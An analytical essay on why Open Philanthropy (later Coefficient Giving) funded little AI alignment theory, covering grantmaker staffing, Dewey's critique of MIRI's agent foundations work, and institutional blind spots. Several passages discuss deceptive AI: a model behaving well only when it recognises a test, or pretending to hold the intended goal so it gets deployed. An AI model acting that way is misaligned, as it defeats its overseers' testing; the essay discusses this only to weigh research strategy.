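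Cotra's priorities in 2023 also suggest that theory would not have been her first use for extra staff time. She listed four kinds of question that she wanted new staff to help answer. Three concerned interpretability, attacks on AI systems, and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. The fourth concerned whether theoretical work on "assistance games", in which an AI system is uncertain what a person wants and has to find out, could inspire experiments on language models. In *AMA*, the technical team said that well over half the value of its 2023 projects would come from evidence of dangerous capabilities and demonstrations of misalignment.

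On the other hand, there clearly was a backlog of some kind. Cotra thought that with more staff, giving could "pretty readily double or more". Something like this happened in 2025, when, according to Mendel, the team tripled both its headcount and its grants in a year while the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If the best opportunities had already been funded, the additional grants should have been worse. This is the team's own assessment, and most of the new money did not go to theory, but it is some evidence that good proposals had been going unfunded.

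### Refusals and better-placed funders

Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy declined to fund projects were wrong. Staff turned down the vast majority of what they saw, as most funders do. Very often, he said, they considered a project good or important but declined it because they had other priorities that quarter or because another funder was better suited to it. That could depend on the other funder's preferences, the size of the grant or how quickly the money was needed.

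This is the clearest statement of the comparative advantage argument from anyone at Open Philanthropy. The argument fits the small and often urgent stipends that theorists ask for. However, Muehlhauser ran the governance team, and his examples came from policy. They were that a policy group outside the United States may do better with local money, and that some organisations prefer a donor with no links to particular AI companies. A theorist in Berkeley working on logical uncertainty gains much less from such independence.

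Defenders of Open Philanthropy also get no more support from his statement than critics do, because they can't assume that a theorist Open Philanthropy turned down was a good applicant who happened to suit another fund.

If the division of labour was deliberate, there should be evidence that staff referred theorists to the smaller funders and occasionally checked that those funders had enough money to support them. Muehlhauser said that his team referred strong proposals to other donors when those donors seemed a better fit, and that in the previous year the teams working on catastrophic risks had helped to move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures. He added that these donors declined most of the recommendations. No comparable account exists of referrals for theorists, although Open Philanthropy's support for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) helped to pay for an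 alternative.

### What an hour of vetting is worth

The argument for leaving small grants to others is easiest to see with numbers. In a recruitment post from May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Assume that this person works 1,800 hours. Then

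$30,000,000 ÷ 1,800 hours ≈ $16,700 an hour.

Now suppose a theorist asks for a $60,000 stipend, and that someone unfamiliar with the research needs 20 hours to vet it. That moves

$60,000 ÷ 20 hours = $3,000 an hour,

less than a fifth as much. To keep up with the average, the grantmaker would have to decide in about 3.6 hours. A Manifund regrantor who already knows the theorist's research might need only two hours, and so move $30,000 an hour.

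The 2026 figure is roughly right for earlier years too. Cotra had recommended about $25 million by mid-October 2023. On the same assumption, she had worked roughly 1,440 hours by then, which comes to about $17,000 an hour. The true rate may have been higher, because Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time on work other than grantmaking, such as advising grantees and hiring. Subtracting that third from the 1,800 hours raises the rate to $25,000 an hour.

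Dollars per hour is a crude measure, though, because it ignores how much good each dollar does. A better one compares a grant with whatever the funder would otherwise have done with the money:

gain per hour = G(v − 1) ÷ h

Here G is the size of the grant, h is the number of hours it takes, and v is the good it does per dollar, scaled so that the funder's least valuable dollar has a v of 1. If the usual grants have a v of 1.5, then at $16,700 an hour they produce a gain worth about $8,300 an hour. The theorist's stipend matches this if its v is about 3.8. So a funder should spend the 20 hours if it thinks a good theorist is four times as valuable as a marginal experiment, but not if it thinks theory is only somewhat better than average.

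Open Philanthropy used similar reasoning in its own recruitment. An investigation that stops a grant moves no money, but *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles* (2023) pointed out that correctly stopping a worthless $200,000 grant is as useful as giving the funder another $200,000.

The staff time needed to vet grants can't justify neglecting theory without some assumption about how valuable theory is. The same problem applies to small grants on any subject. It affects theory more than most subjects because theorists need little besides salaries, so their grants tend to be small, whereas an experimental group can spend large sums on computing.

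A small request can also lead to a much larger grant. Jason Gross once asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing time. At $16,700 an hour, that request would have justified 36 minutes of attention. Mendel talked to him several times, encouraged him to think bigger, and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs behave as intended. They founded a company called Theorem. Most small requests won't turn out like this, but grantmakers need time to talk to applicants to find out which ones could.

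### The dispute over SFF's temporary evaluators

Muehlhauser's 2026 post began an argument about whether the shortage of grantmakers was real and, if so, avoidable. He wrote that Coefficient Giving often finished hiring rounds with fewer new staff than planned, and that millions of dollars would usually go unused for another year as a result. Hazell had already estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating AI safety grants full-time. While on Muehlhauser's governance team, Hazell regularly saw proposals that might well have met the bar for funding wait too long or be turned down, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. If this happened there, it almost certainly happened on the technical team when Cotra was running it alone.

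Four days after Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) did not have the same problem. SFF recruits temporary evaluators, sometimes including Alexander. They look at applicants for a month or two, then move millions of dollars based on fairly simple judgements about which groups are good and short of money. Alexander argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do it too, or SFF is doing harm and should stop. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

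Muehlhauser replied the next day with four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It might want a wider range of donors.
- It might have uses for the money that do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff could not keep rechecking every grantee.
- It might be waiting in the queue.

Only the last two are about staff time, and the second is a judgement about merit. He was not familiar with many of SFF's latest grantees. He knew specific things about some of them that made him less enthusiastic, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices.

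He also said that most of the staff time his team gained from the hiring round would probably go into working out strategy and creating new organisations, including finding founders. This takes far longer than answering applications, which as far as he knew was all that SFF did. Coefficient Giving had closed a governance request for proposals to make time for it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) likewise describes Coefficient Giving as usually finding grants through its own research. This may well be the best use of staff time, but it is a choice, and it leaves less time for an unknown theorist who sends in a good proposal.

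Alexander's dilemma leaves out the possibility that SFF's quick decisions are good on average but include many mistakes that a slower process would avoid. Coefficient Giving could reasonably want both quick and slow funders to exist. But then it should welcome more quick, roughly judged grants in areas its own staff can't cover, such as theory in 2022 and 2023.

Others in the discussion doubted that more hiring was the answer. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that there were about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker, which did not seem unmanageable to him. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant number was how many people could work on AI safety if funded. Another commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate each grant less thoroughly. Hazell answered in June that, as far as he could tell,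 grantmakers across the field were already investigating grants less thoroughly than a year earlier.

Coefficient Giving has also begun to use temporary help, through MATS fellowships in which people work as junior grantmakers on its technical team. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows help lead investigations and process incoming proposals, and may write part of a future request for proposals. They work alongside permanent staff and have less independence than SFF's evaluators, but the arrangement suggests that some of the work never needed a hard-to-find senior specialist.

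### Why not give the money to people who had time?

Regranting is the strongest objection to the staffing explanation. If Open Philanthropy had money but no time, it could have paid people who understood theory, and who had time but little money, to choose the grants. If staff had spent 100 hours setting up a $5 million alignment theory fund run by outside experts, they would have moved $50,000 per hour of work, three times the average rate in Muehlhauser's recruitment post. Even if the fund had taken 300 hours to set up, it would have matched that average.

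Open Philanthropy knew how to fund other grantmakers. In 2022, when nobody was running its technical programme, it launched a $150 million Regranting Challenge to support grantmakers outside its own focus areas. The money went to established grantmakers with long records, such as the Gates Foundation, for a tuberculosis vaccine, and Development Innovation Ventures, a programme inside the American government's aid agency. Alignment theory had no such grantmaker, except perhaps LTFF, which Open Philanthropy did support but which also had to cover the rest of AI safety and several other subjects.

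Regranting has drawbacks that staff hours don't measure. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* praises a few of Manifund's regrantors for their exceptional technical understanding, but finds that many of the best seem inactive and calls some of the other choices very questionable. A funder that hands out budgets has to pick the right people, accept some grants it would not have made itself, and share the blame if one goes badly. It also has to know enough about a subject to tell which experts deserve a budget, so regranting doesn't fully solve the original problem.

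Still, suitable people seem to have been available, at least by 2025. In a comment on Mendel's post, a public critic of Coefficient Giving reported sending it a list of about ten people who could judge technical alignment research well. Many of them did not want to give up their research for a grantmaking job, but would have been interested in regranting. Muehlhauser had described the same reluctance in 2023, when he explained why technical grantmakers were so hard to hire, and regranting would have avoided this problem.

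In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures agreed to try something similar. *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced a fund that expected to give away $15–25 million in its first round, with about $5 million from Moskovitz and a further commitment if the round went well. It uses the same S-process as SFF. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the first evaluators, explains that donors can follow whichever evaluators they trust or bring their own. The fund is open to projects of every kind, so theorists have to compete with other applicants. But its evaluators can direct Moskovitz's money to a theorist without waiting for Coefficient Giving to hire someone who understands the work.

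## Second explanation: considered skepticism about theory's relevance to deep learning

Open Philanthropy closely examined one body of alignment theory years before its technical team shrank to one person. In 2016 it asked a dozen people to review agent foundations research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The next year Daniel Dewey, who led its technical AI safety work, published a long explanation of his doubts about that research. The main evidence for later years is two requests for proposals, from 2021 and 2025, which show which kinds of theory the staff wanted but contain much less of the reasoning.

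### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hires might add. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, the problem that logical induction addresses. The other concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) split up the papers so that two of them read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student acted as outside reviewers. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

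Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. One paper impressed its outside reviewer, who thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Opinions differed on a draft by Kosoy, who later founded CORAL. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for.

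The advisers' opinion of the agenda's relevance matters more here than their opinion of its quality. They generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did).

In 2016, the scenario in which agent foundations research looked least useful was one among several. By 2025, it was the one Open Philanthropy was planning for. The organisation's technical team wrote in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. The advisers' objection may therefore have grown stronger without anyone at Open Philanthropy looking at agent foundations again.

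Still, Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought that versions of the research could have significant value. The review also included no outside assessment of the fifth result, on logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. In 2017, this work won over an outside machine learning researcher and led to a much larger grant.

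### Dewey's argument

"Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for the core of its agent foundations research. The research sought a complete, principled account of how an ideal system would reason and make decisions in pursuit of a goal if efficiency didn't matter. The closest existing example is AIXI, a mathematical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Its mathematics also places the agent outside the world it reasons about, and MIRI's researchers wanted a theory without defects of that kind.

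Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, first had to work out why MIRI thought this research so important. He and others had spent over 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions of the case. These versions didn't seem to capture MIRI's views very well, and Open Philanthropy's staff did not find them persuasive. He fell back on a simple one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems nobody will be able to intervene once they are capable enough.
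2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. The safe route to advanced AI therefore starts with such a description.

Dewey agreed with much of this. He thought existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying in most or all of the ways MIRI said, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted that MIRI's research would produce a description that AI developers could use.

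His main reason was that he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker case for the research than the one MIRI was making. He expected that if the approach were going to work on advanced AI, some early results should already apply to current systems. He said that attempts to apply such a result were the most likely way for him to become more optimistic.

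He also saw how such a theory could be correct and still useless. Developers would have to approximate it to run it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Or the theory's concepts might fit real systems badly. For example, a neural network that predicts its next input could in principle be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method in AIXI, but that description might not help an engineer understand why the network fails.

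Dewey put the chance that the research would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%, and followed the number with a question mark. Much of that 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the systems of 2017. The most capable systems are still large neural networks, so by his reasoning the figure should probably be lower now.

It also counted against MIRI that its agent design work had few strong advocates in AI, even among people who took the risks seriously. MIRI's other topics had attracted more interest, and researchers at the academic centre CHAI were publishing on one of them, corrigibility (the property of accepting correction). Dewey therefore doubted that MIRI's unusual style and distance from academia explained the lack of interest in agent design.

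He acknowledged MIRI's decision theory as a counterexample. He was fairly sure it was a very significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, and in that case he did blame social dynamics and poor communication. But he thought the cases differed because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory supported his high opinion of it, while the agent design work had no equivalent support in AI. The favourable review of logical induction that Open Philanthropy reported that October came close to providing such support.

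Drawing on Christiano's writing, Dewey favoured the alternative of training systems directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a chain of steps that people had endorsed. The system would not need to imitate human judgement perfectly, as long as it noticed unfamiliar situations and checked with people before doing anything drastic. A commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because it had received far less criticism. Christiano replied that he was already writing his ideas as code, which made them easier to attack, and that MIRI would run into many of the same problems. Solomonoff induction, for instance, is unreliable in ways similar to machine learning.

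| Dewey's claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| The research will apply to early advanced AI | about 25% |
| If mature, it would help significantly, supposing little other alignment research | about 20% |
| Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising | about 75% |
| If mature, it would help significantly, supposing a reasonable amount of other research | about 10% |

If success with the alternative would make MIRI's research useless, and the 20% and the 75% are independent, the result is 20% times the remaining 25%, or 5%. Dewey's final figure is 10%, twice as high, presumably because he allowed that parts of MIRI's research might be necessary even for the alternative.

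The 10% applies only if the research matures. If it had, say, a one-in-five chance of maturing in time, the overall chance of a significant benefit would be 2%. Even a 2% chance of significantly reducing the risk of a global catastrophe could easily be worth a few million dollars a year.

Dewey was still "excited to support at least some" of the research. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants at the time to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks, and agent design was poor at attracting such people. But few other funders were likely to pay for this work, and MIRI could use more money immediately. He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about helping it grow, but he wanted enough work to continue for Open Philanthropy to find out if he was wrong.

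Dewey's skepticism, as he stated it, supports a modest and steady budget for agent foundations, but Open Philanthropy made no grant in 2022 that was clearly for agent foundations. This is the main difficulty for the second explanation. Either the staff became more skeptical after 2017, or something else also influenced its grants.

### Soares's reply

A year before Dewey's essay, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had tried to pinpoint the disagreement in his response to the 2016 review, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). He agreed with one adviser that people would most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. He explained that MIRI didn't plan to build AI out of theorem provers, and that it used logic because logic was the best available tool for studying how a reasoner with limited computing power should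 handle questions it can't fully work out.

Another adviser had written that real agents would mostly reason by heuristics, so the paradoxes of formal logic would probably not affect them. Soares answered that if a heuristic approximates a method that doesn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either.

He guessed that the underlying disagreement was about how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was also more optimistic than the advisers that basic research could influence what kind of transformative AI came first.

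In a comment on Dewey's essay, Soares accepted most of the four-step summary but rephrased the step about minor mistakes. He expected any large program to contain plenty of harmless bugs. He worried about a small decision early in the design that would make the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared this to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of recording the text's length, which is still a major source of security holes. He thought that if a careful project failed, the developers might well see that their system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in any reasonable time.

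Soares thought AIXI was a poor precedent for judging whether basic theory is useful, because it mainly combined ideas that the field already used. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Bayesian arguments help to justify methods in machine learning, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. These examples show that basic theory can be useful, but they are selected successes, so they provide little evidence about how often equally elegant theories fail to produce anything useful.

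Events have counted against Soares's view that basic research could change what kind of AI came first. Even Richard Ngo, who is formerly of OpenAI and enthusiastic about agent foundations, concedes in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that the world has come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. How hard alignment is without principled understanding remains an open question, because nobody has yet had to align a system far more capable than people.

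### Four cases for the same research

The two sides were not always arguing about the same claim. With money from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the arguments for MIRI's research into four cases:

- **Incidental utility:** the research teaches something useful about safety, whether or not it deserves priority.
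- **Deconfusion:** people are too confused about notions such as agency to align advanced AI, and the research can reduce the confusion even if it never yields an exact theory.
- **Precise specification:** the research can yield a theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up.
- **Prediction:** the research can yield a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network that nobody understands.

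Prediction is far more demanding than precise specification, because it requires a theory that works for every system rather than for at least one.

Rice and Manheim read Dewey as objecting to precise specification, or perhaps to prediction, because he argued that even an exact theory might be useless for real systems. But the MIRI staff they quote mostly argue for deconfusion. Dewey's point that approximations could take too much computation does little to weaken that case, because a developer can think more clearly about agency without running any of MIRI's algorithms.

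Other critics did address deconfusion. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that an inexact theory supports at most one step of inference, and that several steps separate a theory of agency from a finished AI system. Ngo, years before his present enthusiasm, pointed out that safety research on machine learning also reduces confusion. Both arguments weaken the claim that MIRI's research is indispensable, though neither makes it worthless.

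John Wentworth, whose research on natural abstractions was later funded by small grants, is unusual in explicitly aiming for prediction. If he succeeded, the complaint that theory has nothing to do with deep learning would largely disappear, because a theory of all agents would cover trained networks that act as agents. But Christiano seems to expect the details of good reasoning to be messy, in which case there may be no neat theory to find.

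According to Rice and Manheim, the research deserves top priority only if safety work on machine learning is unlikely to succeed and at least one of the last three cases holds. A funder who is hopeful about experiments can therefore deny it top priority without disputing its mathematics. Refusing to fund it at all is harder to justify, because Rice and Manheim found that most people in these debates, including critics, saw value in pursuing several approaches at once.

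### The 2021 request for deep learning projects

Open Philanthropy's next major statement about technical research left MIRI's kind of work out altogether. For Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, due in January 2022, applicants had to work with deep learning systems. They could ask for up to $1 million over two years, in one of four directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks, such as AI systems that score well on their stated objective in ways nobody intended;
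- improving human feedback on tasks that are too complex or slow for people to judge easily;
- interpretability;
- truthful and honest AI.

A mathematician could still have applied under the interpretability direction, which included finding large-scale structures that make neural networks easier to understand. A theorist might do this well. But a proposal about idealised agents that didn't involve neural networks fit none of the directions.

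The background section shows that other approaches had been considered. One footnote mentions that researchers might argue from a system's internals or training that its goals will stay acceptable, even when people can no longer give useful feedback. This is quite close to what some theorists hope to do. Another quotes Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* that good behaviour in a controlled test proves little, because a hostile system that is intelligent enough would also behave well until someone released it.

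Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote that section and warned that it might not represent the views of Open Philanthropy as a whole. Beckstead had left by the time proposals were due. The request is good evidence of what two influential grantmakers wanted in 2021, but weaker evidence of what the institution thought.

A call for deep learning projects also does not imply that theory is worthless. Dewey had wanted grants to bring machine learning researchers into the field, and a call for experiments on neural networks is an obvious way to do that. Open Philanthropy might have issued the same call if it had thought theory equally promising but less useful for recruitment.

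### Theory in the 2025 request

Three years later, Open Philanthropy explicitly asked for theory. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites and three as areas where it would apply a high bar. Under the heading "Trust from first principles", the team pointed out that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of validated theories of how they work, and said it wanted something similar for AI.

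Open Philanthropy starred one of the two areas under this heading, estimating rare misbehaviour. *TAIS RFP* (2025), its detailed guide to the areas, describes this as one of the team's favourite topics for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to solve this problem with heuristic arguments.

There are two main ways to estimate how often a network will produce a rare bad output. Researchers can choose inputs that make the output more likely, then correct the estimate for that choice. Or they can model the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculate how often it would stray far enough to produce the output. The team preferred the second method, called activation extrapolation, because it may work even when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. The team also wanted test cases in which ordinary sampling is barely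 feasible, so that researchers can check a theoretical estimate against the true frequency.

The other area was the theoretical study of inductive biases, which had neither a star nor a dagger. Many different networks can fit the same training data equally well, and inductive biases are the tendencies that determine which of them training produces. This matters for safety because a system that has learned the intended goal may behave identically during training to one that is only pretending, so that its developers will deploy it. With a theory of inductive biases, researchers might be able to tell which is more likely. The team's suggested projects included a study of how real deep learning departs from the idealised limits that singular learning theory describes.

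But the team thought that, wherever possible, researchers should answer questions about today's language models with thorough experiments instead of mathematics. It reserved theory for questions that experiments can't settle, such as what a model would do across every possible input. To be eligible, applicants studying inductive biases had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and check that real networks did not commonly violate their claims. Their results also had to be of a kind that could feasibly apply to systems like language models.

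These conditions turn Dewey's 2017 objection into an entry requirement. He had wanted someone to apply an axiomatic theory to a current AI system. The 2025 team wanted theorists to plan from the start how they would connect their work to such systems. Someone using singular learning theory could meet the requirement by measuring a network's effective complexity during training. A theorist with a guarantee for an ideal infra-Bayesian learner would have much more trouble, unless they could show that real networks behave enough like one.

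The team also described its list of areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", so a missing topic or star doesn't necessarily mean the team judged that work to have little merit.

### What the daggers meant

The three areas with daggers were conceptual work on AI risk, new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, and more transparent architectures. Conceptual work included research on the nature of agency, so the 2025 request covered agent foundations. But the team wrote that progress in understanding agency had been extremely difficult and "divorced from real-world AI systems", partly because the systems being studied do not exist yet. It preferred proposals with some connection to experiments.

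Open Philanthropy said it set a high bar for conceptual work because the topic "has historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It added that its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones.

It gave almost the same explanation for transparent architectures, which are language model designs that are easier for people to understand. That topic is mostly engineering. Applicants had to plan on eventually building a model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small language model. So the dagger cannot have been a mark against theory in general. The staff used it for topics that attract clever people but have produced less than their appeal would suggest, when the staff did not trust themselves to pick the exceptions.

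The explanation also combines skepticism about theory's tractability with an admission of limited expertise. The admission belongs with the first explanation. The two are compatible, since a funder can see that a field has produced few results without being able to tell whether the next proposal will be different. But a theorist whom Open Philanthropy turned down under this rule could not have known which was responsible.

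Open Philanthropy used different wording for moonshots, writing that the topic had "failed to make clear progress", especially on ideas that could compete with current models in how much computing power they need. It repeated the admission about expertise but still offered planning grants of three to six months to help applicants develop a full proposal. It was "extremely far from certain" that the existing research directions would be enough to make superintelligent AI safe.

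### Which kinds of theory the skepticism covers

| Kind of theory | Open Philanthropy's documented attitude |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations | doubts about relevance in 2016 and 2017; high bar in 2025 |
| Conceptual work on AI risk | high bar in 2025 |
| Learning theory for neural networks | welcome in 2025, if it holds for real networks |
| Estimating rare misbehaviour | a favourite in 2025 |

The skepticism on record is mainly about agent foundations and other work that has little contact with neural networks. The second explanation is strong for agent foundations, because Open Philanthropy spent hundreds of hours on the question and published its reasons. It is weak for learning theory, because nothing in the 2016 review or Dewey's essay counts against singular learning theory, which is about the kind of model companies now build. If skepticism kept Open Philanthropy from funding Timaeus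 in 2023, the staff had not published that skepticism, and it had softened by 2025.

Even for agent foundations, the detailed review is old and covered papers from 2015 and 2016. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory and Wentworth's work on natural abstractions came later, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a comparable review of either. The 2025 guide links to Kosoy's defence of her agenda as an example of good writing about a research programme, so someone on the team knew of it, but it is unknown whether anyone studied it as closely as Dewey studied MIRI's work.

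### Whether experiments carry over to superintelligence

Theorists' best reply is that experiments have a relevance problem too. Suppose testers try a model on n inputs and see no disasters. If the true disaster rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. After a million clean tests, there could still be 3,000 disasters in a billion uses.

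More testing would reduce that number, but the calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. If the model can recognise a test and behaves well only when it recognises one, the assumption fails however large n is. This is a statistical version of Bostrom's argument, and it becomes more worrying as models become more capable.

Open Philanthropy largely accepted this in 2025. It wrote that many safety techniques would probably fail as AI advanced, because they depend on the AI being unable to completely outsmart people. One of its examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dewey had said in 2017 that significant problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about MIRI's research. He was thinking of training on the steps of reasoning, which is somewhat different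 from training on ratings of finished answers. But the concern about human feedback is still a reason to revisit his 10%, as is the success of neural networks, which favors lowering it.

However, the theorists' reply doesn't show that their own results will transfer. A theorem about ideal agents can hold at any level of capability, but only for systems that satisfy its assumptions, and real networks may not. Experiments on real networks don't need those assumptions, but their results cover only networks of roughly the same capability. Someone who prefers experiments is betting that today's networks resemble much more capable ones more closely than ideal agents resemble any real network. That is more likely to be true if capability grows smoothly than if systems change character once they can deceive their testers.

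Theory about neural networks has a smaller gap to cross, so the reply supports work on rare misbehaviour and inductive biases more clearly than it supports decision theory. Ngo thinks agent foundations can cross the larger gap. In his view, Christiano's framework contrasted alignment work on existing methods with "understanding intelligence", as though this were useful only for building a new kind of AI from scratch. Ngo wants to use that understanding to align neural networks that companies would build anyway. If that is possible, the success of deep learning counts against agent foundations much less than Open Philanthropy's advisers assumed in 2016.

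Others who know the subject well disagree. In the comments on Ngo's companion post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, one early contributor to agent foundations wrote that it has little connection to aligning the AI systems now in development, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Another commenter thought intelligence too complicated for theories as neat as those of physics. A defender of such theories answered that motion and life must have seemed just as complicated before Newton and Darwin, and another pointed out that few people have seriously tried to develop them, compared with the effort that has gone into deep learning. An agent foundations result that helped someone explain or repair a working network, the kind of result Dewey asked for in 2017, would do more to settle the dispute than these analogies.

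## Third explanation: an institutional blind spot

Skepticism does little to explain why Open Philanthropy was slow to fund singular learning theory and other mathematical work on neural networks. Some critics suspect that the staff never evaluated that research. On this view, the funder's habits and contacts kept it from noticing work it would have wanted to support.

### What counts as a blind spot

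A program officer who understands a good proposal and decides it won't help may be making a mistake, but doesn't have a blind spot. An officer who leaves the proposal in a pile for lack of time, knowing that some of the pile is probably good, doesn't have one either.

Open Philanthropy had a blind spot about theory only if the research served its aims and it could easily have found this out. It must also be true that its procedures or contacts kept this information from the people making decisions, and that they would have acted differently if they had known.

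Critics can point to the funder's own stated aims. In an essay on "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failed grants for a few very large successes, Open Philanthropy argued that philanthropists can support work whose importance takes deep knowledge to recognise and which is hard to justify to a wide audience. Alignment theory fits that description well. In 2016 Open Philanthropy also conceded that its approach risked leaving many decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views".

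In October 2023 Ajeya Cotra wrote that her team covered far too little of the field, and named alignment theory as a subject in which she might hire a specialist. A funder that knows what it is missing doesn't have a blind spot in this sense, so this explanation fits best for the period before that date and for theory about neural networks.

### A missing step in the plan

The most serious version of the charge came from a critic in an online discussion, who thought that Open Philanthropy's technical grants relied on a two-stage plan. Researchers would use existing methods to keep AI systems of roughly human ability cooperative, and those systems would then work out how to align far more capable ones. The critic thought that people couldn't safely use the systems' solution unless they understood the problem much better than they do now, and that this would take mathematics and technical philosophy,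 which the funder was barely paying for.

If this was the plan, Open Philanthropy was neglecting something its own strategy needed. The critic thought Open Philanthropy's size made the neglect worse, because other donors might assume it was already funding enough technical research. The critic had also recently met two people who did research they didn't believe in because that was where the jobs were, and who had more or less burned out.

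However, the two-stage plan is the critic's reconstruction. The staff may have thought about the second stage and concluded that AI systems could do most of the theory, which would again be a disagreement rather than a blind spot. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker has since written that the organisation has, or is developing, answers to questions such as what its "theory of victory" is and which projects are on the critical path. Those answers would show whether anyone had considered theory's place in the plan.

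### Advisers from one circle

Program officers who can't judge a proposal themselves ask people they know. If those people have similar training and read the same things, they tend to make the same mistakes. Their agreement looks like independent confirmation, so the program officers stop seeking other opinions.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n advisers are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average opinion is then only as reliable as that of

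n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. With four advisers and a correlation of 0.6, this comes to about 1.4.

There is some direct evidence of such a circle. Three of the four technical advisers in the 2016 review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were machine learning researchers. But the fourth, Paul Christiano, was the most optimistic about MIRI, and Open Philanthropy also consulted outside professors. Another critic described Open Philanthropy in later years as an "intellectual monoculture" in which people felt pressure to check with one another before speaking or acting. This is one person's impression, from a discussion mostly about policy, and nobody has shown that the pressure affected a theory grant.

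The small funders also depended on personal networks. According to one manager, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) expected managers to withdraw from decisions about romantic partners, very likely about anyone with whom they had an employment or housing relationship, and probably about close friends. Managers disclosed other relationships but by default still took part. Theorists may have done better at the LTFF because its circle included more people who knew their work.

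### Funding what produces results

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) describes how a field can drift away from its hardest problems without anyone intending it. Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't trust their sensors. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small but tangible results. It is easy to see that he has results, but very hard to measure whether they make humanity safer. He keeps going, funders keep paying him, and over time the field fills up with people like him.

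This can happen even if no grantmaker dislikes theory. Wentworth allows that a funder who drops Alice may be right that she has produced nothing. The funder's mistake would be treating her lack of results as strong evidence against her line of research.

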